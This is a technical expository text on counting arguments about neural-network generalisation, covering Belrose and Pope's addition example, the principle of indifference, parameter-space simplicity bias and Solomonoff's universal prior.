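Belrose and Pope work out the numbers for a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are $10{,}000^2=10^8$ possible problems. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers and

$$19{,}999^{\,10^8}\approx 1.1\times10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

functions from problems to answers. Writing down just one of them as a table would take about 179 megabytes. They take the training set to be 992 problems, about one in every 100,000. Fixing those answers leaves

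$$19{,}999^{\,10^8-992}\approx 2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

fitting functions. The training data cut the number of functions by a factor of more than $10^{4{,}000}$ and barely changed the exponent.

Belrose and Pope wanted the share of these functions that answer more than half of the unseen problems correctly, but it was too small for their software, which rounded it to zero. A short calculation by hand gives its size. Let $N=99{,}999{,}008$ be the number of unseen problems. A function drawn uniformly from the fitting ones answers each unseen problem correctly with probability $p=1/19{,}999$, independently of the others. The number of correct answers therefore follows a binomial distribution with a mean of about 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 71. To answer more than half correctly, the function must be right on every problem in some set of $N/2$ problems. There are fewer than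 $2^N$ such sets, and the chance of being right throughout any one of them is $p^{N/2}$, so

$$\Pr(\text{more than half correct})<2^N p^{N/2}=(4p)^{N/2}\approx10^{-184{,}900{,}000}.$$

The exact binomial tail is only slightly smaller, at about $10^{-1.85\times10^8}$. Multiplying it by the number of fitting functions gives roughly $10^{245{,}000{,}000}$ functions that fit the training data and get most new problems right. This is a large number but a negligible share of the fitting functions.

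In the example, from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on training sets of different sizes and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. Performance improved along one power law up to about 415 training problems and along a steeper one after that. This curve is incompatible with uniform sampling from the functions that fit the training data, which would give 0.005% accuracy on unseen problems whether there were 400 training problems, 992 or 50 million.

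### What the mismatch refutes

Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD is very unlike uniform sampling from the functions that fit the training data and that the network can represent. But their calculation counts all fitting functions, including those the network cannot represent. By the $2^B$ bound, a network with fewer than about 45 million 32-bit parameters cannot compute every table of answers to the addition problems. The functions it can compute might generalise much better, on average, than the rest. The proof of the theorem would fail if only these functions were counted, because it requires every combination of answers on the unseen inputs to be available.

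The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues helps to close this gap. A network that can memorise random labels for 50,000 photographs can presumably also give 40,000 of them their true labels and the other 10,000 any labels at all. If we count two solutions as the same when they agree on these photographs, the network has $10^{10{,}000}$ solutions available, one for each way of labelling the last 10,000. Fewer than one in $10^{6{,}700}$ of them label at least 85% of those 10,000 photographs correctly. Yet the same network, trained on true labels, reached 85% accuracy on photographs it had not seen. The networks that researchers deliberately trained to fail on new inputs give little evidence about the share of solutions that are bad.

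Belrose and Pope also argue from network size. A wider network can represent more functions, and most of the additional ones do badly on new inputs, so if functions were sampled uniformly, wider networks would generalise worse. In practice they usually generalise better, and never worse, provided that researchers adjust the starting weights and step size to suit the width. That most of the additional functions are bad is again an assumption about representable functions, but it would be a strange coincidence if each increase in width added mainly good ones.

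This evidence refutes only the hypothesis that $Q$, the distribution of functions that training finds, is uniform or nearly uniform over the fitting functions. It does not show whether the unevenness comes from the volume of parameter space that good functions occupy or from an implicit bias of SGD. The formula for expected accuracy also shows that the learner alone cannot explain above-chance accuracy. If networks beat chance on many tasks, then the tasks people give them are also far from a uniform sample of possible truths.

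The argument is a poor guide to new cases even if "other things equal" means, as a defender might say, that it is only a default to use until there is evidence of a bias. That reading avoids a contradiction, but the default gave the observed result odds of one in $10^{6{,}700}$, and in a new case we don't yet have the evidence to correct it.

### Whether a uniform distribution over functions exists

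Equal weights are easy to define for addition, where there are finitely many problems and answers. Whether they make sense for networks in general was one of the main disputes in the online discussion that followed Belrose and Pope's essay. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that counts over functions are not well defined in general. Alex Turner, another researcher in the field, replied with a definition. For a classifier that turns $d$ numbers into $K$ scores, one for each label, the set of fitting functions is

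$$\mathcal F=\{f:\mathbb R^d\to\mathbb R^K \mid f\text{ picks the correct label for every }x\in X_{\text{train}}\},$$

where $X_{\text{train}}$ is the set of training inputs. Turner added that the network's parameters can be used to describe the functions in it.

The definition determines which functions fit, but counting them also requires a measure because $\mathcal F$ is infinite. A measure derived from the parameters gives more weight to functions that more parameter settings produce, so it doesn't treat every function equally. Functions can be weighted equally if the parameters have finite precision. Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, accepted that the argument is well defined for representable functions, though he considered this an extremely unnatural way to formalise it. He doubted that uniform sampling makes sense for functions in general without further constraints.

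The difficulty is less serious when the set of labels is finite, because we can then draw a label for each input independently, even if there are infinitely many inputs. This defines a probability distribution over functions, and accuracy on any finite test set is again at chance level. But a function drawn this way jumps at random between neighbouring inputs, however close they are. If the inputs form a continuum, the distribution does not assign a probability to a statement such as "the function is wrong on less than a tenth of the interval from 0 to 1".

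Numerical outputs raise a more basic problem. A uniform distribution over all real numbers would have to give every interval of length 1 the same probability. The real line divides into infinitely many such intervals, so their probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of 1. We could limit the outputs to a fixed range, but the answer would then depend on the range and the scale, as it depended on the range of $c$ for the polynomials that pass through four points. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that uniform distributions over general spaces are ill-defined and, in some cases, do not exist.

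Measuring the volume of a set of functions does not avoid the problem. In ordinary space, moving a shape does not change its volume. In the usual infinite-dimensional function spaces, a ball contains infinitely many separate smaller balls of equal radius. If moving a ball left its volume unchanged, the smaller balls would all have the same volume. The large ball would then have infinite volume if theirs were positive, and zero volume if theirs were zero.

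On digital hardware, the number of possible functions is finite again. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about $10^{7{,}398}$ possible inputs, and each output has a limited number of digits. Belrose could therefore answer Hubinger by pointing to functions on a finite set of whole numbers, which are well defined. But a uniform count depends on the number format, and there is no special reason to treat any format as the right measure. About half of all the numbers in the standard 32-bit floating-point format lie between −1 and 1, for example, so giving every representable output the same weight favours small outputs.

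Hubinger also argued that even where a count of functions is well defined, it is the wrong count. The most basic requirement for a formal model of deep learning, he said, is that it predict generalisation, and weighting functions equally predicts overfitting. He would count algorithms instead. Hubinger and Belrose agree that weighting functions equally gives the wrong answer, but they disagree about which other counting arguments fail for the same reason.

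### The principle of indifference

The step from "more" to "more likely" applies the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. A familiar difficulty is that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The chance of rolling a six is 1/6 if the possibilities are the six faces and 1/2 if they are "six" and "not six". Most people would say the faces are the right division, because "not six" combines five of them.

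In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a problem with no such obvious remedy. He asked how likely a randomly drawn chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chord is longer exactly when it passes within half a radius of the centre.

| What is uniformly distributed | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
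| The chord's two ends, along the circumference | With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other falls on the third of the circumference between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| The chord's distance from the centre, from zero to one radius | The distance is less than half a radius | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, over the area of the circle | The midpoint falls in a central disc with half the radius and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

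All three methods treat the possibilities evenly, and none lumps several chords together. They disagree because chords that are spread evenly by one standard are bunched by another. Likewise, the probability of "always 0" in the 27-setting network depended on whether functions or settings counted equally.

A real chord comes from some physical procedure, such as marking two points on a rim or rolling a rod across a disc, and the procedure determines the answer. Training is also a procedure, and it produces each function with a definite frequency. The principle of indifference is at most a way of guessing those frequencies before anyone has measured them.

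Belrose and Pope think the principle of indifference is a bad way to guess. They argue that coins and dice obey it because people build them to, and that if coins were unfair, we would use other objects for random decisions. Even a die violates the principle if we count every orientation as a possible outcome, because it almost never comes to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope take such paradoxes to show that the principle is invalid in general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that philosophers and statisticians have long given up on the uniform distribution as an objective expression of ignorance.

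The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a restricted version of the principle of indifference in his book *Paradox Lost*, which Belrose and Pope quote. He proposes that when one variable explains another, indifference should apply only to the explanatory variable, and the other's probabilities should follow from it. Suppose a machine makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 1 cm. If every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, only an eighth do. When the machine works by setting the length, length explains volume, so Huemer's rule gives the answer of one half. The rule also works for the die, because the way someone throws it explains how it lands. A smooth spread of probability over the possible throws gives each face a probability of about 1/6 and the corners almost no probability.

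For neural networks, Huemer's rule is a reason not to weight functions equally. A network's parameters explain which function it computes, so indifference should not apply to functions directly. The starting values, the data and the steps of SGD in turn explain the parameters. Indifference is hardly needed for the starting values, because the programmer chooses their distribution and writes it into the code. If the distribution is unknown, the rule still does not determine which scale to use. Equal weight for equal ranges of a parameter differs from equal weight for equal ranges of its logarithm, and neither scale explains the other.

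Belrose and Pope reject both the unrestricted principle and Huemer's proposal. In the online discussion, Belrose said that the overfitting argument's mistake was using indifference at all, no matter what is counted. Turner thought at least part of the mistake was counting functions instead of parameter settings, and Hubinger said he would be happy to count parameter settings if anyone understood them well enough to do it. On all of these views, giving every function equal weight is a mistake, so the addition example cannot decide between them.

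Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a counting argument. Belrose accepts calculations that weight each function by its probability under the starting distribution, but does not call them counting arguments, because they rely on knowledge of that distribution rather than on ignorance. The substantive disagreement is about how to reason about the functions that SGD ends at, whose distribution nobody has written down. Hubinger would use whichever prior seems closest to deep learning among those that allow a calculation. Belrose would draw no conclusion from a count until someone had shown that training follows the measure used in it.

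## Counting parameter settings

The main alternative to weighting all functions equally is to weight each one by the share of parameter settings that compute it. In the network with 27 settings, "always 0" gets a weight of 12/27 and AND gets 1/27. The strongest argument for the volume hypothesis is that simple functions tend to be computed by the most settings. If the true function is simple, most of the settings that fit the training data should also do well on new inputs.

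### The function prior

Suppose we draw a network's parameters from a distribution $P_{\text{par}}$, such as the bell curve that programmers commonly use for starting weights. The *function prior* is the probability that the resulting network computes a given function $f$:

$$P(f)=\Pr_{\theta\sim P_{\text{par}}}(f_\theta=f).$$

Here a function means a list of labels for a finite set of inputs, because the parameter settings that compute an exact numerical function usually have zero volume.

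Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, bring in the training data $S$ with Bayes' rule. A function that fits the data perfectly keeps its prior probability, and every other function drops to zero. Dividing by the total that remains gives the posterior:

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}\ \text{ if } f \text{ fits } S,\qquad P(S)=\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g).$$

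$P(S)$ is the chance that a randomly drawn network fits the data. For the 27-setting network and its two training examples, it was 15/27, so the posterior probability of "always 0" was 12/15. Training data rule out some functions but do not change the relative probabilities of the rest, so any difference in their probabilities must come from the prior.

Spare parameters are one reason the prior is uneven. When a function needs only a few hidden units, the others can be disconnected, and each weight that is then free to vary multiplies the number of settings that produce it. Functions that need every unit don't gain settings this way.

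### A bound from description length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(f)$ of a function is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints its table of outputs. A table of 128 zeros has a very short program, while a typical table of 128 random bits has no program much shorter than the table itself.

Functions with high complexity cannot have high prior probability if the network itself is easy to describe. Suppose a short program specifies the network's design and the distribution of its parameters. Given unlimited time, a computer could use it to work out $P(f)$ for every function and then assign each function a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. Standard codes need about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits for $f$. The program and the codeword together identify $f$, so

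$$K(f)\le\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}+c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(f)\le2^{-K(f)+c},$$

where $c$ covers the description of the network and does not depend on $f$.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a practical version of this bound, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

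$$P(f)\le2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. The bound holds only if the map from parameters to functions is much simpler than the functions themselves and many parameter settings give the same function.

This is only an upper bound. It prevents complex functions from having high probability but allows simple functions to have low probability. A network that gave each of the $2^{128}$ possible tables the same probability, $2^{-128}$, would satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the argument does not prove that a map is biased, only that any bias will follow this form. However, a function found by random sampling will typically have a probability close to the bound on a logarithmic scale.

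Another limitation is that $\tilde K$ only estimates $K$, which no program can compute for every function. The usual estimate here is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is roughly the number of times a new pattern appears as the table is read from left to right. It detects repetition but misses other kinds of order. For example, the binary digits of $\pi$ look random to a Lempel–Ziv compressor, even though a short program can generate them.

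### Random networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether real networks have such a bias. They used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one yes-or-no output. It has $2^7=128$ possible input combinations and can compute almost all of the $2^{128}\approx3.4\times10^{38}$ functions on them. They drew up to ten billion parameter settings at random and counted how often each function appeared.

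If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no function twice. Instead, some functions appeared again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank $r$ had a probability close to

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\ln(2^{128})}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

This formula is Zipf's law, which word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow, and it has no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. The million most common functions together get about 16%, although they are a negligible fraction of all functions. Switching between bell curves and uniform distributions of various widths barely changed the pattern.

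Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the functions' probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover only about the first eight, so the rest is extrapolated from the fitted law. The bias toward simple functions is better established. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and they also tended to have short Boolean formulas and outputs that seldom change when one input changes.

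The same approach works for photographs, but any particular labelling of a thousand images is too rare to appear twice in a random sample, so its probability has to be calculated. In the limit of infinitely many units per layer, the outputs of a random network on any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve, called a Gaussian process, whose correlations depend on the network's design. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked this approximation against direct sampling on ten images and found very close agreement. They drew 250 random labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from a four-layer network. The more probable labellings were simpler, as measured by how many images lay near a boundary between classes.

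The function prior also yields a guarantee on test error. If $\epsilon$ is the average error of networks drawn from the posterior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1}.$$

This is a PAC-Bayes bound. It sets an upper limit on the error, and the limit is smaller when the prior makes the training labels more probable. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two, and compared the networks' errors with the bound. Their datasets included MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing.

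| Images | Convolutional network: error | Bound | Fully connected network: error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

Guessing would give an error of 50%, so the bounds for CIFAR-10 are almost worthless as guarantees. The MNIST bounds are far better than equal weights could provide. The convolutional network's bound of 13.4% implies that $P(S)$ for the digits was roughly $10^{-620}$, whereas equal weights would have made it $2^{-10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-3{,}010}$. The bounds also rose with the true error when Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced growing shares of the training labels with random ones. However, the bounds apply to networks drawn from the posterior, while the errors in the table come from trained networks, which may behave differently.

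### Ordered and chaotic networks

Mingard and colleagues point out that earlier work could not vary the networks' bias towards simple functions, so some other property might have explained why they generalised well. They found a way to vary this bias in networks with tanh units by changing $\sigma_w$, the spread of the random weights. When $\sigma_w$ is small, the network is "ordered", and differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer. When it is large, the network is "chaotic", and small differences grow, so neighbouring inputs are more likely to get unrelated labels.

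Mingard and colleagues used the same seven-input problem with a network of ten layers, each 40 units wide. They drew 100 million parameter settings at each of several spreads from $\sigma_w=1$ to $\sigma_w=8$, and the bias towards simple functions weakened as the spread grew. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with $\sigma_w=8$ did much worse than those with $\sigma_w=1$ on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data stayed at chance level on all targets.

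What makes this result informative is that even the chaotic network strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at $\sigma_w=8$ the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function. That was not enough, because complex functions are so much more numerous. About $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their total probability is proportional to

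$$2^K\cdot2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the two effects cancel, so every level of complexity has the same total probability. At $\alpha=0.9$, a function of complexity 120 is about $10^{27}$ times less probable than one of complexity 20, but the functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times more probable than those of complexity 20. A randomly drawn network can therefore be almost certain to compute a complex function even when each simple function is far more probable than each complex one.

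The measurements fit this account. At $\sigma_w=1$ the total probability was nearly the same at each level of complexity, while at $\sigma_w=8$ it was heavily concentrated on complex functions. After training, the ordered network usually found a function simpler than the target, and the chaotic network usually found a more complex one. In another test, Mingard and colleagues trained on 100 inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. Raising that limit above the target's complexity steadily increased the uniform learner's error but hardly affected the ordered network, which seldom found functions more complex than the target.

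Changing $\sigma_w$ changes both the prior and where training starts, so Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome without reference to training. A function that errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^n$. They multiplied the prior at each level of complexity by this factor, taking $\epsilon$ from the most accurate functions they could find at that level. The products matched the main features of what training found, for both values of $\sigma_w$ and for several targets and training-set sizes. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to the starting point alone, though the method predicts only how complex the solutions are, not which ones appear.

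Mingard and colleagues found similar behaviour in fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Wider spreads and more layers, which both push a network towards chaos, increased test error. The advantage of the more ordered networks shrank when random labels replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST labels. These problems are too large for the full calculation, so the evidence here is only that the results resemble those from the seven-input case.

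The prior over functions depends on the network's design. Mingard (2025) reports in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that a chaotic tanh network with infinitely many layers has a uniform prior. Counting parameter settings then gives the same answer as counting functions, and a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data does no better than chance on unseen data. If a prior favours simple functions too strongly, the learner underfits many targets. Mingard argues that efficient learning requires a prior between these extremes, one that follows Zipf's law.

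In ReLU networks, by contrast, the bias barely changed with $\sigma_w$. Teney and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined many architectures with random weights and no training data. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, the overwhelming majority of each architecture's parameter settings give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but need not be. ReLU units, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard range) keep it low. Other architectures favour more complex functions, so simplicity bias is a property of common architectures, not of neural networks in general.

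### Guess and Check

The experiments show which functions random parameters tend to produce. To show that randomly chosen networks that fit the training data generalise, we also need to know how much data it takes to rule out the ones that generalise poorly. The simplest learner to analyse is *Guess and Check*, which repeatedly draws a full set of parameters at random until the resulting network makes no errors on the training data. Its output is a random draw from the posterior.

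Let $p$ be the prior probability of drawing a network that agrees with the true function on every input that can occur. Guess and Check needs about $1/p$ guesses to find such a network, though it may stop earlier at another network that fits the training data. Either way, it chooses from a list of about $1/p$ functions. The list does not depend on the training data, because the learner could have drawn all its guesses in advance.

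A function with an error rate of at least $\epsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon n}$. Among $1/p$ functions, the expected number with such an error rate that fit all the examples is therefore at most $e^{-\epsilon n}/p$. Once $n$ is somewhat larger than $\ln(1/p)/\epsilon$, the learner will probably stop at a function with an error rate below $\epsilon$.

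Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turn this reasoning into a theorem for problems with two labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Guess and Check finds a network with error below $\epsilon$ if the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{\ln\frac1p+3\ln\frac2\delta}{\epsilon}.$$

The theorem assumes that the true function determines every label without noise, that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the test inputs, and that $p<1/2$ and $\delta<1/5$. The number of parameters does not appear in the theorem.

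Suppose the true function has prior probability $p=2^{-1000}$. With $\delta=0.01$, about 7,100 examples are enough for an error below 10%, and 50,000 examples bring the error below 1.5%. Guess and Check would need about $10^{301}$ guesses, which is infeasible. The number of guesses grows as $1/p$, but the number of examples grows only as $\log(1/p)$, so a method can be far too slow for training and still describe a population of networks that generalises.

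The theorem differs from the older one that Wilson uses to argue that generalisation needed no rethinking. Wilson's bound depends on the prior probability of the function the learner finds, whereas this theorem uses the prior probability of the true function. The learner may end at a different function with a far lower prior probability.

Buzaglo and colleagues also derive a statement about volume. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, networks with an error of $\epsilon$ or more make up less than a fraction $\delta$ of those that fit, where

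$$\delta=2\exp\left(-\frac{\epsilon n-\ln(1/p)}{6}\right).$$

With $p=2^{-1000}$, 50,000 examples and an error threshold of 5%, that fraction is below $10^{-130}$. Under the theorem's assumptions, bad fits are therefore a tiny minority of parameter settings, even though they are an overwhelming majority when every function counts equally.

Parameter counting is not better for every target. In the 27-setting network, it helped when the target was "always 0" and hurt when the target was AND.

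### Targets that a narrow network can compute

The bound is useful only if $p$ is not too small, and nobody knows the true function for real problems. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore ask how small $p$ can be if some narrow network, the "teacher", computes the true function exactly. The learner's network, the "student", has the same number of layers but more units in each. Every parameter takes one of at most $Q$ values, including zero, and the prior gives each value equal probability. The activation function must map zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do.

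The proof counts how many of the student's parameters must take particular values for it to copy the teacher. Take one hidden layer, no biases, $d_0$ inputs, $d^*$ hidden units in the teacher and $d$ in the student. The student copies the teacher if:

- $d^*$ of its units have the teacher's incoming weights, which fixes $d_0d^*$ values;
- those units have the teacher's outgoing weights and all the others have outgoing weights of zero, which fixes $d$ values.

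The incoming weights of the surplus units can be anything. The probability of copying the teacher is therefore at least

$$p\ge Q^{-(d_0d^*+d)}.$$

With 100 inputs, five teacher units, 1,000 student units and 16 possible values per weight, the student has 101,000 weights, but only 1,500 of them need particular values. The theorem requires about 42,000 examples for an error below 10% with 99% confidence. A bound based on all of the student's possible settings would require about 2.8 million. Using the teacher's design directly would require about 14,000, so the student's extra width only about triples the number of examples needed.

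Surplus units add more to the number of examples needed when the network is deeper, because every weight from a surplus unit to a unit that copies one of the teacher's must be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving each unit an additional scaling parameter removes most of this increase, because setting that one parameter to zero switches off the whole unit. The number of examples then grows with the teacher's size plus a term proportional to the student's width. Many practical networks include such scaling parameters, for example as part of batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values during training.

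The main assumption is hard to check on real image problems. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test errors of standard networks on ImageNet. To match ResNet-18's error of 30%, the teacher could have only an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet-18, or about 241,000 parameters. To match ResNet-50's error of 25%, it could have only a twentieth as many as ResNet-50, or about 159,000 parameters. These are substantial networks, but a teacher must label everything correctly, and no known network does that even on MNIST. Failing to find a teacher would not prove that none exists, because narrow networks are much harder to train than wide ones.

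For weights that vary continuously, Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar theorem about networks with one hidden layer, no biases and leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. An exact copy of the teacher then has zero volume, so a copy only has to label the training set correctly. They add the assumption that no training example lies too close to the boundary where one of the teacher's units changes its behaviour, or to the boundary between the two labels. This margin plays the role that the number of values per weight played before. On inputs drawn from a bell curve, the margins were about as small as the computer's numerical precision, and the bound was no better than the one for weights with finitely many values.

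Similar results hold outside neural networks. Berchenko (2024) analysed a "naive algorithm" and applied it to Boolean functions represented by randomly drawn trees. Pakman and colleagues note that this algorithm is equivalent to Guess and Check. The analysis makes the same kind of assumption about the target, namely that it is a simple function. Such a function has many equivalent trees and hence a relatively large $p$, so a random tree that fits the data is likely to generalise.

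### Noisy labels

The theorems above require perfect labels, and real labels contain errors. Suppose that each label has an independent chance $q$ of being wrong. A network that fits $n$ labels exactly must reproduce the particular pattern of mistakes. There are about $e^{nH(q)}$ typical patterns, where

$$H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The patterns' prior probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so whatever the prior, $P(S)$ is at most about $e^{-nH(q)}$ for most patterns. The PAC-Bayes bound then stops improving as data accumulate. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the bound cannot guarantee an error below about 28% on new labels from the same noisy source, while the best possible predictor would have an error of 10%.

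*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel et al., 2024) studies deep, fully connected networks with binary weights, trained on labels from a teacher network plus noise. It proves that a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data shows tempered overfitting. Counting parameter settings thus predicts that fitting noise does some harm, which agrees with the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues.

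Buzaglo and colleagues avoid exact fitting by letting Guess and Check stop when the training error falls below a threshold. The guarantee still holds, but the number of examples it requires grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

### Simple for the network

The main objection to all these results is that a network's bias towards simple functions helps only if the true function is simple in the same sense. This limit is unavoidable because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to the ordered network, the chaotic network and the uniform learner. Pakman and colleagues object on these grounds to treating volume as a fundamental explanation. Whether a parameter setting generalises well depends on the true function as well as the network, so a large volume of good solutions results from a simplicity bias that suits the true function.

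The word "simple" also needs a definition independent of the network. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, because we can always choose a code that gives the most probable functions the shortest codewords. By that standard, even a network that overfitted badly would favour simple functions.

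Arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19, illustrates the problem. The functions $x$ and $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ agree at $x=4$, 8 and 11, but at $x=0$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Most people would choose $x$ after seeing the three points. Belonging to a small family of functions does not justify that choice, because each function belongs to a family of 361. The family containing $x$ has the form $a_1x+a_0$, and the one containing the cubic has the form $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$.

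Defenders of parameter counting can reply that they measure simplicity independently of the network's own probabilities. Their measures are Lempel–Ziv complexity, formula length and sensitivity to changes in the input, all of which correlate with the network's prior. They also predict that networks should do well on structured targets and badly on random ones, and that weakening the bias should reduce performance most on simple targets. These predictions could have been wrong, but experiments by Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues support them.

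The measures do not always agree. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, can be described in one sentence and computed by a short program. Mingard studied a discrete type of network whose designs correspond one-to-one to logical formulas made of ANDs joined by ORs, and showed that its prior falls exponentially with the length of the shortest such formula. For seven inputs, parity requires 64 ANDs of seven terms each, the most that any function on seven inputs needs. Parity is therefore among the most complex targets for this network, and the network generalises badly on it.

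A remaining question is why the tasks people care about suit the networks they use. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of networks across many sciences reflects something deep about the structure of the natural world. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success alone cannot justify the bias, because inferring that future tasks will resemble past ones is a form of learning, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too. They look for a justification in short computer programs. Small networks can directly encode small logical circuits, so a preference for narrow networks is related to a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question whether the bias in parameter space extends to short programs in general.

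## Counting programs

Hubinger would count algorithms instead of functions, and the standard way to make that precise is to count computer programs. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out a prior over everything that a program can compute. Like the no-free-lunch count, it starts with equal weights, but it assigns them to strings of bits instead of functions. This produces a strong preference for simple functions.

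### Random bits and short programs

A universal machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. It reads the program from a tape of 0s and 1s, and each program marks its own end, so the machine never reads the bits that follow. Suppose a fair coin decides every bit on the tape. The machine runs a particular program of length $L$ if the first $L$ bits match it, which happens with probability $2^{-L}$. That is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program.

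The *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, of a function $f$ adds up the chances of all the programs that compute it:

$$P_U(f)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=f}2^{-|p|},$$

where $U$ is the machine and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. The shortest program contributes $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$ is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. A theorem of Leonid Levin shows that including the longer programs multiplies this by at most a constant. Some tapes make the machine run forever, so the weights add up to less than 1. Dividing each weight by the total turns them into probabilities and leaves their ratios unchanged.

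Counting tapes gives the same numbers. There are $2^N$ tapes of length $N$, and $2^{N-L}$ of them begin with a given program of length $L$, because the other $N-L$ bits can be anything. So the program's share of the tapes is $2^{N-L}/2^N=2^{-L}$. Shorter programs get more weight because they leave more bits free.

Hubinger describes this as indifference across infinite bit strings. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose called that a misnomer, since no probability distribution can give each of infinitely many strings the same positive probability. Hubinger replied that the indifference applies to each bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that this produces the preference for short programs. Belrose knew the derivation but still thought that requiring programs to halt built in a bias.

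Fair coin tosses define a distribution over infinite strings. Any single string has probability zero, but the set of strings that begin with 011 has probability 1/8. The bias comes from the convention that the machine stops reading its tape at the end of the program and ignores the rest. The halting requirement does not create the bias, since dividing the probabilities by their total does not change their ratios. Belrose is therefore right that the prior contains a substantive assumption, though the assumption lies in the design of the machine.

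### Memorising a line

Hubinger uses this prior to locate the mistake in the counting argument for overfitting. Suppose one program needs $n$ bits and then stops. Another needs $2n$ bits for its basic logic, plus $m$ bits that determine what it does on unseen inputs. Counting behaviours gives $2^m$ versions of the longer program and only one of the shorter. But on a tape of $2n+m$ bits, the shorter program leaves $n+m$ bits free, so $2^{n+m}$ tapes encode it, while only $2^m$ tapes encode some version of the longer program. The shorter program therefore has $2^n$ times as many tapes as all versions of the longer one combined, however large $m$ is.

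He also set an exercise in which the reader has to find the faulty step:

1. A learner with a universal prior sees finitely many points on a line. It could learn the line or memorise each point.
2. There is only one way to implement the line.
3. A program that memorises the points can do anything elsewhere.
4. Since there are more ways to memorise, memorising has more total weight.
5. So the learner will memorise.

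Belrose and Pope's criticism of indifference suggests that the fourth step is wrong. Hubinger accepts that step and rejects the second. Many different programs draw the same line, and anyone can produce more by adding comments or other bits that do nothing.

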